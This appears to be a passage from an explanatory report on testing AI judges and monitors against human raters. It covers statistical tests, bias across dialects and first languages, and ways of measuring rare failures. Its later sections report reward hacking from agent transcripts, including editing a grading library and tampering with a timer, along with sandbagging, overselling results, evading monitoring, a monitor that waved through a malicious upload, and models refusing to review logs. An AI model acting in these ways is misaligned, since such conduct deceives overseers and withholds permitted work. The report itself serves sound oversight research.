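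About 100 items were often enough. Among models that passed with 300 items, the typical minimum was 111. This shows how few items a good judge can need, and is no reason to trust a judge that fails with 100. In simulations with four possible labels and 200 items, judges more accurate than the human raters passed 98% of the time. With only two labels, this fell to 82%. Many reviewers give one of two verdicts, such as approve or block, so evaluators should plan to test them on more items.

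The most serious limit of both tests is shared bias. If people and the model make the same mistakes, replacing a person with the model leaves agreement as high as before, so the tests can't detect those mistakes. Omar and colleagues simulated this by giving the people a tendency to choose one particular wrong label. A judge that was more accurate than the people passed every time if it had the same tendency, but 91% of the time if it didn't. So a judge can fail because it avoids a common human error. Noisier judges still rarely passed.

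A judge that labels at random can pass when people barely agree with each other. This happened in 6–12% of simulated runs where human agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62–92% of runs where it was below 0.05, because a random judge is a fair replacement for people whose own labels are nearly random. A judge can also pass against the panel as a whole while matching one group within it poorly.

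### When an equivalence test gives opposite verdicts

A model can pass AltRA-Test by raising agreement, but to pass the equivalence test in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* it has to leave agreement almost unchanged. The researchers replaced each person in a panel in turn with GPT-4o mini and compared the average alpha before and after. As a check, they also replaced people with random labels. They did this for ratings of films from the MovieLens website and for judgements of how true political statements were, using statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact:

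| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the panel | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha with people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average equivalence margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed the equivalence test on MovieLens and failed it on PolitiFact, though it hardly changed alpha on either. It failed because of uncertainty. The researchers based the margin on the difference in agreement between two groups of people, and on PolitiFact this difference varied so much from run to run that its standard deviation was nearly as large as the margin. A failed equivalence test means only that the data could not rule out an important difference.

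*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* attributes the opposite verdicts to the tasks, because checking facts takes more knowledge than rating films. Some separate evidence supports this explanation. The model kept its ratings near the middle of the scale, while people more often called statements plainly true or false. This difference had little effect on alpha.

But even a pass on the PolitiFact test would have shown little. Replacing one person in 43 with random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, about a quarter of the margin, so with enough data random labels would have passed too. The MovieLens test was better in this respect, since random labels lowered alpha by 0.035, more than the margin. Its p-values, though, tended to fall as the researchers drew more resamples from the same 100 items. More resampling adds no new information about the raters, so the p-value of 0.004 probably overstates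 the strength of the result.

Equivalence is also hard to establish. Omar and colleagues built an equivalence version of their test and ran it on simulated judges that were exactly as noisy as the human raters. The simulated judges passed 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A few hundred items may well be too few for a developer who wants to know whether a model preserves the full range of human opinion.

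### What "held out" demands

All these tests assume that the judge was developed without using the test items. The simplest way to violate this assumption is to adjust the judge's prompt until it agrees with the human ratings on those items, and then report that agreement. Example cases in the prompt also have to be taken from other items, and any cut-off for turning scores into verdicts has to be set using other items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools for building AI judges rarely separate the data for adjusting the judge from the data for validating it.

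Trying several prompts and reporting the best one is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose a judge is just bad enough that it should fail, but has a 5% chance of passing by luck. With five independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 23%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because different prompts for one model tend to produce similar labels.

Omar and colleagues found 71 passes among 201 pairings, and 95 when a pass with any of up to five prompting methods counted. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, gave 83. The higher figure indicates what good prompting might achieve, but some of the extra passes may be luck. A developer relying on one of those extra passes should choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

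Ratings can also leak through the model's training data. Two of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used are popular public benchmarks, so the models may have already seen them and their human labels. The researchers tried to limit this risk by choosing mostly recent, little-known datasets, one of which is available only on request. For a company testing its own judge, newly collected private ratings are safer.

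### Judges that favour their own family

Fresh ratings do not help if the test items leave out the outputs on which the judge is biased. Arawjo mentions that AI judges are systematically biased towards longer or more confident responses, responses in certain positions, and their own responses. The last bias, called self-preference, matters for automated oversight because companies often use one of their own models to review another.

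A high overall agreement score can hide a judge's bias toward one model. Suppose people compare 400 pairs of answers, each with one answer from model X and one from model Y, and prefer each model 200 times. A judge from the same model family as X agrees with them on 84% of the pairs, which is a higher rate than most human raters reach with each other. But of the 64 pairs where it disagrees, it chooses X on 48 and Y on only 16. The judge therefore gives X a win rate of 58%, compared with 50% from people.

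Evaluators can detect a judge's bias toward its own model family by counting how often it errs in favor of an output and how often it errs against one, separately for outputs from its own family and from others. This requires human ratings of the same outputs, because a judge that often prefers its own family's outputs may be right that they are better.

Preference leakage is a related problem that arises when the judge, or a closely related model, wrote some of the training data for the model under review. The trained model picks up the judge's habits of style and content, and the judge then rewards them. This can happen across companies, as when a developer uses another company's model both to write training examples and to grade the result. The grades may then show an improvement that people would not see. Outsiders usually can't check for leakage because they don't know where the training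 data came from. Using judges from several unrelated families helps, but if one of them wrote the training data, its scores still need a separate check against human ratings.

Such a check would be worthwhile in *Judge's Verdict*, where the judge that exceeded the human level of agreement by the most, Mixtral 8x22B, was also one of the four models that had written the answers. This doesn't show that it favoured its own work, and judging against reference answers gave it less opportunity to do so than judging quality without them would have. But a developer who wanted to use Mixtral as a judge would need separate error rates for its own answers and the other models' answers.

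### Correcting the judge instead of replacing people

Many evaluators only need to know how people would have rated a large set of outputs on average, which doesn't require a judge that can stand in for a person. They can have the judge rate everything, have people rate a small random sample, and use those ratings to correct the judge's average. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Arawjo credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced it in *Science*.

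The correction is needed even when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated how often a biased judge would lead researchers to find a difference between equally good systems. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when agreement between judge and people was about 0.80 to 0.90 on several standard measures, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a noisy judge's random errors hide its bias, while with a precise judge even a small bias produces a statistically significant result. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk but did not remove it.

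Suppose that the judge alone rates N items, and that both the judge and people rate another n. Write f for the judge's score and y for the human one. The corrected estimate of the human average is

θ = (average of f over the N items) + (average of y − f over the n items).

For example, suppose an automated judge passes 84% of 10,000 answers that people haven't rated. People then rate 200 more, chosen at random, and pass 78% of them, while the judge passes 85% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on those 200 is seven points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 84 − 7 = 77%.

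If the judge and the people disagreed on 22 of the 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate is about 4.5 points either way. The human ratings alone would give an estimate of 78%, give or take 5.7 points, and it would take about 320 of them to match the corrected estimate's precision. The uncorrected judge ratings would give 84%, give or take 0.7 points, but that much narrower interval doesn't account for how the judge's ratings differ from people's.

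Power tuning multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. The weight depends on how useful the judge is. A weight of 0 uses the human ratings alone, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. With large samples, a bad judge should therefore not make the estimate worse than using the human ratings alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.75, and the 200 human ratings combined with the judge's scores give about as precise an estimate as 345 human ratings alone.

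The gain depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With power tuning, each human rating is worth about

1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − s))

ratings, where s is the share of all items that people have rated. Arawjo built a free software package, evalstats, that applies these corrections, and used simulations to derive rules of thumb for it. A judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, which means a correlation of about 0.63. In the simulations, this made the human ratings worth about one and a half times as many. Below 0.2, a correlation of about 0.45, the judge is too poor to use.

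By this standard, both small models that Tiwari tested fail, with ρ² of 0.08 and 0.12, even though they gave almost the same scores every time. The 36 models that passed the correlation test in *Judge's Verdict* are well above the threshold, at 0.64 or more. The judge in the invented example barely passes, at 0.43, even though it gave the same verdict as people on 89% of the answers.

The method corrects an average but not the individual verdicts, so it is much better suited to benchmark scores than to approving an agent's next action. It also corrects the judge towards the human ratings, so it carries over any mistakes in those ratings.

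The sample must also be random. If people rate only the cases that were easiest to find, or those the judge was unsure about, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The evalstats package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human ratings, because the method works badly with very few. Fifteen is only the minimum for running the calculation. If 5% of items are harmful, a random sample of 15 will contain none of them nearly half the time.

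## Does the match hold for every group of people and every kind of case?

An agreement score averages over all the cases in a test, so it can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose that a judge agrees with human raters on 85% of cases in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and on 55% of the rest. Its overall agreement is

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% = 82%.

If people agree with one another 80% of the time in both groups, the judge looks slightly better than a person overall, even though it is 25 points worse in the smaller group. The judge's average falls below 80% only if the smaller group makes up more than a sixth of all cases.

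Evaluators can split the results by group, but a random sample of 300 cases would contain only about 30 from a group that makes up 10% of cases. If the judge agreed with people on 21 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate would run from about 54% to 86%. Agreement for that group could be much lower than for everyone else or no lower at all, so evaluators usually have to collect extra cases from small groups.

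Something similar happens in Texas, where an automated engine scores most of the written answers in the state's school reading and writing tests. The engine also estimates how likely each score is to match a human one. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives average agreement on short answers, both for a random sample and for those with low confidence:

| Short answers | Two people give the same score | The engine gives the final human score |
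|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The engine does better than a second person on the random sample but clearly worse on the hard answers. Texas sensibly sends low-confidence answers to people and uses their scores.

### Which groups to compare

Evaluators can check the match by group of raters, by group of people affected by the verdicts, by language or by type of content, and each comparison needs different data. To compare groups of raters, they need several people from each group to rate the same cases. To compare groups of people affected, they need to know who wrote each text or whom each decision concerns. If a judge has been tested only in English, they need new ratings for every other language from people who read it well. Types of content are the easiest to compare, because evaluators only have to sort the cases they already have.

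How well AI judges match people also depends on the quality being judged. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and a panel of three AI judges rated replies from 25 language models on five traits. The human and AI ratings had a correlation of 0.63 on how guarded each model was, but only 0.25 on deference, which here means keeping to the request and withholding opinions. Some of this difference arose because the human ratings of deference were much less reliable. Even a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of only about 0.56 on deference, compared with 0.79 on guardedness.

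### When groups of raters disagree

AltRA-Test checks whether swapping one human label for the model's lowers a panel's agreement. It draws its panels from the whole pool of raters, so the largest group has the most influence on the result. Omar and colleagues simulated this with two groups that had different right answers for every item, in sizes from nine and one to five and five. A judge that followed the larger group often passed, sometimes even when it made more random errors than the people did, while a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the other group dominated, even if it made fewer. The difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

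This is fine if the aim is to reproduce the pool's overall view. Omar and colleagues propose two variants of the test for cases where each group's view matters.

The group-wise variant runs the test separately for each group, with panels drawn only from that group, so every item needs at least three labels from each group. Evaluators can require the judge to pass in every group or only in those that matter for the decision.

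The equivalence variant is for data without group labels. It also fails a judge that raises agreement by more than the margin, because such a judge may be making people look more united than they are. With the usual margin, only 3% of simulated judges that were more accurate than the people passed, compared with 98% on the ordinary test. A failure doesn't show whether the judge has left out a group's view, or which group's. The simulations varied only the judge's random errors, so they don't show how reliably this variant detects a judge that ignores a minority.

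Omar and colleagues tried testing by group on DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. The raters' age, education, gender and race define 13 overlapping groups of 7 to 75 people. When the panels came from the whole pool, four models passed with their best prompts: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's small open model Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma passed in all 13 groups. Gemini and Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, while Luna failed in that group and two others.

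All of these failures were narrow. They show that the data could not rule out an unacceptable loss of agreement, not that the models served Latinx raters badly. Latinx raters also agreed with one another more than any other group did, with an alpha of 0.25 against 0.20 for the whole pool, so a poorly matched judge could lower their agreement more. The passes are not very strong evidence either, because human agreement was below the recommended minimum of 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups.

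### Dialect and first language

The people affected by a judge's verdicts may also write differently from those whose ratings trained it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied this with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They translated 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, into the dialect using rules that speakers had checked. They measured how often 17 reward models still gave the better reply the higher score.

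Every model was less accurate in the dialect, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave out a PIN, but in the translated version it scored the refusal lower.

A drop of this size would barely change the overall score. If 5% of a company's prompts were in the dialect, a four-point drop on them would lower average accuracy by 0.2 points.

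The results for text that people wrote themselves are less clear. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which one text was in the dialect and the other was a human translation into mainstream English. Six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine significantly favoured the dialect and two showed no significant preference. Most of these texts were tweets, and none came with a prompt, unlike the text reward models normally score. The machine translations had the right format but may have read oddly. The researchers assumed that the original human preferences still held after translation and did not have people rate the translated replies. The study therefore shows that the models did worse in the dialect, but not whether people would have done better.

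Even agreement that is nearly the same in every group can hide a difference between them. For Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. There were 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. The model put 78% of essays in the same band as the human raters (low, medium or high), and this figure varied only from 76% to 80% across languages. Yet its errors differed greatly:

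| Essays in the same band as the human score | German writers | Japanese writers |
|---|---|---|
| All essays | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Essays that people rated medium | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| Essays that people rated high | 85.6% | 51.6% |

The model marked down nearly half of the Japanese writers' best essays. In every band, it scored native speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than native speakers of East Asian languages.

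This might be bias, or the model might be picking up real differences. The public data contain only the bands, so we can't rule out that the European writers were nearer the top of each band. The number of training essays in each language doesn't seem to explain the gap. Korean and Spanish writers contributed almost equal numbers, yet the model scored Korean writers lower than average for their band and Spanish writers higher. The original human scores, before grouping into bands, would settle much of the question.

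Some of these checks find no problem. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which deals with French, reports no bias by language, gender or task, at least where human raters agreed strongly.

### What essay scoring requires

Testing companies had to decide when a machine could replace a human rater long before language models were used as judges. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) ask for five kinds of evidence. The scoring method should suit the purpose of the test, and its scores should agree with human scores, relate sensibly to independent measures and generalize across tasks. Evaluators should also examine the consequences for the whole population and for subgroups.

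Their framework is the source of several numerical criteria that testing programmes still use:

- **Agreement.** The quadratic weighted kappa between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70. This version of kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size. A correlation of 0.70 is also acceptable, because it means that the automated scores account for about half of the variation in the human ones.
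- **Drop from human agreement.** Kappa between the machine and a person should be less than 0.10 below kappa between two people.
- **Difference in average scores.** The machine's average should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. For subgroups, the limit is tighter, at 0.10.

The last criterion catches a bias that agreement can miss, because a machine may agree well with people even if it scores every essay from one group slightly too low.

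Applying the agreement threshold to each group can also mislead. Gayed's model just passes overall, with a kappa of 0.702, but only two of the 11 languages reach 0.70, and German has 0.531. Kappa tends to be low when a group's scores are close together, and people had put almost 99% of the essays by German writers in the top two bands. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the model treats German writers unfairly. The difference in average scores is a better guide to fairness.

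Texas used these criteria in spring 2024, when its system scored 9.7 million answers. The Texas Education Agency broke the results down by seven student groups, but allowed each group the same 0.15 difference as the whole population. All the essays and one-point questions met its criteria for every group. One of the eight two-point questions missed the criterion for exact agreement for boys and for students still learning English.

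The tighter limit would probably have flagged more differences. When scores were averaged over each type of question, the engine's scores for every group were within 0.05 standard deviations of the human scores. But on one third-grade question, the engine's average for all students was 0.13 standard deviations above the human average. Averaging across questions hid this difference, which was almost certainly above 0.10 for boys, girls or both.

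Scores can also meet the usual criteria and still be poor. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe a test question with a kappa of 0.86 and a difference in averages of only 0.01. They prefer to check how well a machine predicts the true score, which is the average that an answer would get from a very large number of raters:

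PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting true scores) / (variance of true scores).

A perfect machine gets 1, and one that gives every answer the average score gets 0. On this question, the machine got only 0.25. Unlike kappa, the measure doesn't penalise a machine for random errors in the human ratings. However, it requires at least two human ratings for each answer in a sample, and Casabianca and colleagues note that there was no accepted threshold for it.

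### The cost of testing every group

A good judge can easily fail in one group by chance. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, judges that were more accurate than people passed AltRA-Test 88% of the time with 100 items. If such a judge took ten independent tests, one per group, it would pass all of them only about 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰). More items help a lot:

| Items per group | Chance of passing in one group | Chance of passing in all ten |
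|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 28% |
| 150 | 94% | 54% |
| 200 | 98% | 82% |

With three labels per item, testing 200 items in each of ten groups would take 6,000 labels, ten times as many as a single 200-item test. The chance of passing in all ten groups would often be higher than if their results were independent, because groups that share items or raters tend to pass or fail together.

Evaluators should report the estimated difference and its confidence interval for every group, not only whether the group passed. A group may fail simply because it had too few cases. Evaluators should also be careful when they look for groups in which the judge is worse than people. Even if the judge is as good as people in every group, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent tests at the usual 5% level will wrongly suggest a difference.

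Evaluators should choose the groups before they see any results, because otherwise a developer could try different groupings until the judge passed. The best candidates are the groups that mistakes would hurt most and those that earlier studies give reason to worry about, such as speakers of a dialect. The list has to be fairly short. In DICES-350, for example, combining every category of age, education, gender and race would give 90 groups for 123 raters. If a problem turns up in a group nobody planned to test, evaluators should check it on new cases.

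### When the human raters are biased

Matching human reviewers on cases involving a group is a poor goal if those reviewers are biased against the group. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research showing that, in toxicity labeling, tweets in African American Language have often been labeled offensive more readily than other tweets.

A test of agreement with people can favour the more biased of two automated judges. Suppose that people review 1,000 harmless posts in a dialect and wrongly flag 150. A judge that flags the same 150 agrees with them perfectly, while one that flags only 50 of those makes a third as many mistakes but agrees with them on only 90% of the posts.

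One way around this is to test the judge on pairs of texts that differ only in dialect, as Mire and colleagues did. If both versions mean the same thing, the judge should normally give them the same verdict, and evaluators don't need human labels to check this. But the test does not show whether a verdict is right, and it depends on a good translation between dialects. Independent measures, such as students' later grades, can help where they exist, though they may be biased too.

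Evaluators can also ask a careful panel that includes members of the group to rate the cases again, rather than guess what the group wants. Mire and colleagues found that reward models favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect. This may not be plain bias, because they also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

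A judge may also be less biased than the people it replaces and still be biased. If people wrongly flag 15% of harmless posts in the dialect and 5% of other harmless posts, a judge that wrongly flags 12% and 5% would be less biased. But it would still flag harmless posts in the dialect more than twice as often as other harmless posts. Developers should therefore report the difference between groups as well as the comparison with people.

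## How can rare and serious failures be compared?

The failures that matter most in automated oversight are usually too rare to show up in an ordinary test. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one, and catching it is very weak evidence that a reviewer is reliable. Evaluators therefore need to work out how many bad cases a test requires, and then find or create them.

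### How many bad cases a test needs

Suppose that a reviewer catches every one of n bad cases. Its true miss rate, m, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is very close to −m, so

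m ≈ 3/n.

If a reviewer catches all n bad cases in a test, the 95% upper bound on its true miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 20 bad cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 15%, and after 300 it could be 1%. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 bad cases without a miss. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so evaluators need about 4,700 cases.

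Random sampling makes rare failures much harder to compare. If 1 action in 10,000 is bad, a random sample needs 30 million actions to include 3,000 bad ones. Someone also has to identify the bad ones, which would take one person about 260 years of full-time work at a minute per action.

The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand versions of the same dangerous command are closer to one case than to 3,000, because a reviewer that recognises one will probably recognise them all.

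Comparing a model with people also takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% miss rate from a 2% one, evaluators need about 2,300 bad cases for each reviewer. Few people could judge that many without tiring. But a test full of bad cases may keep people more alert than a job in which one turns up every few weeks. If so, the test will underestimate how much they miss at work, and the model will look worse than it should.

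### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Rarity causes a different problem for false alarms. Suppose that a reviewer catches 98% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. Out of a million sessions, it would flag the following:

| Share of sessions that are bad | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98,000 | 45,000 | 69% |
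| 2% | 19,600 | 49,000 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, people would have to check about 52 flags to find one bad session. At ten minutes per flag, checking all 50,930 flags would take one person more than four years. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Another option is to send every flag to a second reviewer. If the second reviewer had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, about 960 true flags and 2,500 false ones would remain. But two copies of one model tend to be wrong about the same sessions, so the real improvement would be smaller.

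### AI auditors on transcripts labelled by people

The 98% and 5% are realistic for at least one kind of misbehaviour. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI judges on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had built this collection of transcripts to check its own monitors.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 to be benign. Most of the others show either reward hacking (cheating on a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

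METR found 103 transcripts in which a model had cheated without being prompted to, but hardly any natural sandbagging and none of the most serious kinds. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of those instructions from the reasoning.

Hall and Thompson reran METR's test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's to make the results comparable. In live use, each log that a model refused to review would have to go to a person or count as a miss.

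At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports a detection rate of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71–81% for sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the grading program and edited the library so that every answer would pass.

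These detection rates are less certain than they look. If the test used all 103 natural cases, 98% means about two misses, which is consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 7%. METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking at the same false-alarm rate, and GPT-5 was its strongest monitor overall, so the choice of transcripts or other details of the set-up probably affect the results considerably. METR found its natural cases through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the data leave out cheating that left no such trace, and automated auditors may well miss it too.

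Some of the missed failures were obvious. In one transcript, an agent supposed to speed up a program instead changed the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the true time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero and praised the agent's legitimate improvements.

The results also don't show whether AI auditors match people. The human labels served as the right answers, so the people who made them were correct by definition. To compare the two, other people would need to read the same transcripts under ordinary working conditions and have their verdicts scored against the same labels.

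### Catching every case or estimating how many there are

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of misbehaviour, because trying to catch more instances produces more false alarms. But they think the models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. A reviewer with 98% detection and a 5% false alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of sessions were bad. If misbehaviour were rarer, there would be far more false alarms for each real catch.

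The second conclusion is right for common misbehaviour but doubtful for rare misbehaviour. Evaluators can subtract the expected false alarms from the number of flags, but they have to know the false-alarm rate precisely. Even if they measured it on all 1,014 reviewed benign transcripts, a rate of 5% would be uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way. If 10% of sessions were bad, the estimate would be between about 9% and 11%. If only 0.1% were bad, the estimate could be between zero and about 1.5%.

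People could check a random sample of the flags to estimate how many bad sessions the reviewer caught. In the example with 50,930 flags, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 38 real cases, which is enough for a rough estimate. The evaluators would still have to add the bad sessions the reviewer missed.

A stricter definition of misbehaviour can also lower the false-alarm rate. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used AI judges to look for agents that oversold their success or weakened the review of their work. The judges examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. They marked a case as severe only if the behaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences.

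In the public sessions, the judges found severe overselling in 1.8% and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. A judge that flags 0.1% of sessions can't have a false-alarm rate much above 0.1% on them, so this one raised false alarms far less often than the auditors in the MALT test. But it may also miss more failures, and we can't tell from the low number of flags whether it does. If the 0.0% means no flags at all in 3,671 sessions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.08% on the rate at which the judge would flag severe evasion. The true rate of severe evasion could be higher, because the judge may miss some cases.

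### Planting serious cases

The most direct way to get enough serious cases is to create them, either by inserting dangerous actions into logs or by instructing a model to misbehave. Anthropic did this with dangerous commands in its study of permission prompts. Evaluators can then test oversight on 3,000 planted cases instead of 30 million random ones, which usually wouldn't be practical.

But planted cases may not resemble real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured the difference for Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to test how another behaves. They showed an AI judge one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which came from real use. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit transcript half the time. For audits designed to tempt a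 coding agent into cheating, it did so only 4.6% of the time.

Kissane and colleagues then gave Petri real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool descriptions and code to build its scenarios from. This raised the figure to 32.8%, a large improvement, but the judge still answered correctly about two-thirds of the time. The comparison transcripts were also a narrow set, since all 25 sessions came from the first author's use of Claude Code.

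Serious scenarios were harder to disguise. When the researchers tested whether a model would resist being shut down, real materials alone left the figure near zero. A more detailed scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. This is partly because serious events look like tests even when they are real. The judge also tended to mistake genuine conversations for fake ones when they contained harmful requests.

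Automated audits still had this problem in October 2026. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a small Claude model trained to investigate other models. It scored slightly higher than the much larger Opus 4.6 on audit quality, 72.7 to 68.0, but both scored low on realism, with 14.0 for the small model and 13.1 for Opus. The training also had to include models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. A test of a reviewer likewise needs ordinary cases, to show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

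Unrealistic test cases could make an automated monitor look better or worse than human reviewers. The monitor may detect signs of machine-written text that people overlook, which would help it catch planted cases but not real ones. Or it may classify a case as only a test and let it through, as Anthropic's monitor did with the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded. Starting with real sessions and changing as little as possible would partly address this problem. OpenAI has used a similar method to estimate how often a new model misbehaves. It takes a representative sample of real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and has the new model write a new final reply to each.

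### Searching for serious cases in real logs

Evaluators can also look for real cases where they are most likely to occur. OpenAI's LASER method ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively") combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for safety evaluations. Judging by the name, the classifiers work on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and the search repeats, with each round building on the last.

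Even a crude signal can help. In another project, OpenAI used AI judges to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a problem with the model's behaviour. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is bad, reviewers using such a signal would need to read about 500 conversations to find each bad one, instead of 1,000. Finding 3,000 bad cases would still mean reading about 1.5 million conversations.

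Targeted sampling finds only the kinds of failure it is designed to find. If the search uses the same signs as the automated reviewer, both will overlook the same cases, and the reviewer's miss rate will look too low. The sample also contains a much higher proportion of bad cases than normal use does.

Importance sampling corrects for the second problem. Evaluators sample suspicious cases more often than the rest, then weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares importance sampling with another approach for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. The same weighting works for logs.

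Suppose a search marks 10,000 out of a million sessions as suspicious. People read 1,000 of those and find 80 bad ones, which suggests about 800 among the 10,000. They also read 1,000 of the other 990,000 sessions and find no bad ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 990,000 could still be bad, which is 2,970 sessions, more than three times the estimate for the suspicious group. The evaluators would have to read many more of the unmarked sessions to rule this out.

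### Extrapolating from near misses

Some failures are too rare for even a good search to find. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use. The paper it introduces, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), proposes forecasting such failures from the prompts that came closest to causing them.

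The method starts by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability that the model will respond badly. This can be a tiny number even if no bad response ever appeared. Let Q(n) be the highest such probability to be expected among n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that under fairly general conditions

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−b),

where c and b are constants that researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks and Q(n) rises.

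For example, suppose that in a test of 10,000 prompts, the highest probability of a bad response is 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) and the tenth-highest is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The tenth-highest stands in for the worst prompt among 1,000. Going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 therefore reduced the size of the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. Two more tenfold increases, with the same reduction each time, bring it to about 1.7, so the worst of a million prompts should get a bad response about 1 time in 50. Trying each of the original 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no bad responses.

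The forecasts were often accurate in the paper's experiments, but they use only ten values, so they depend heavily on which prompts were in the test. The test may also be too small to contain any prompt of the dangerous kind, and a curve fitted to the other prompts will not reveal it. Deliberate attacks need separate tests because attackers search for the worst prompt instead of drawing one at random.

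A newer method needs fewer samples but also needs a second model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, with a less safe variant of it. The blends fail more often, which makes their failures easier to measure. The researchers used them to estimate how often the original fails, with a thirtieth of the samples needed when running the original itself.

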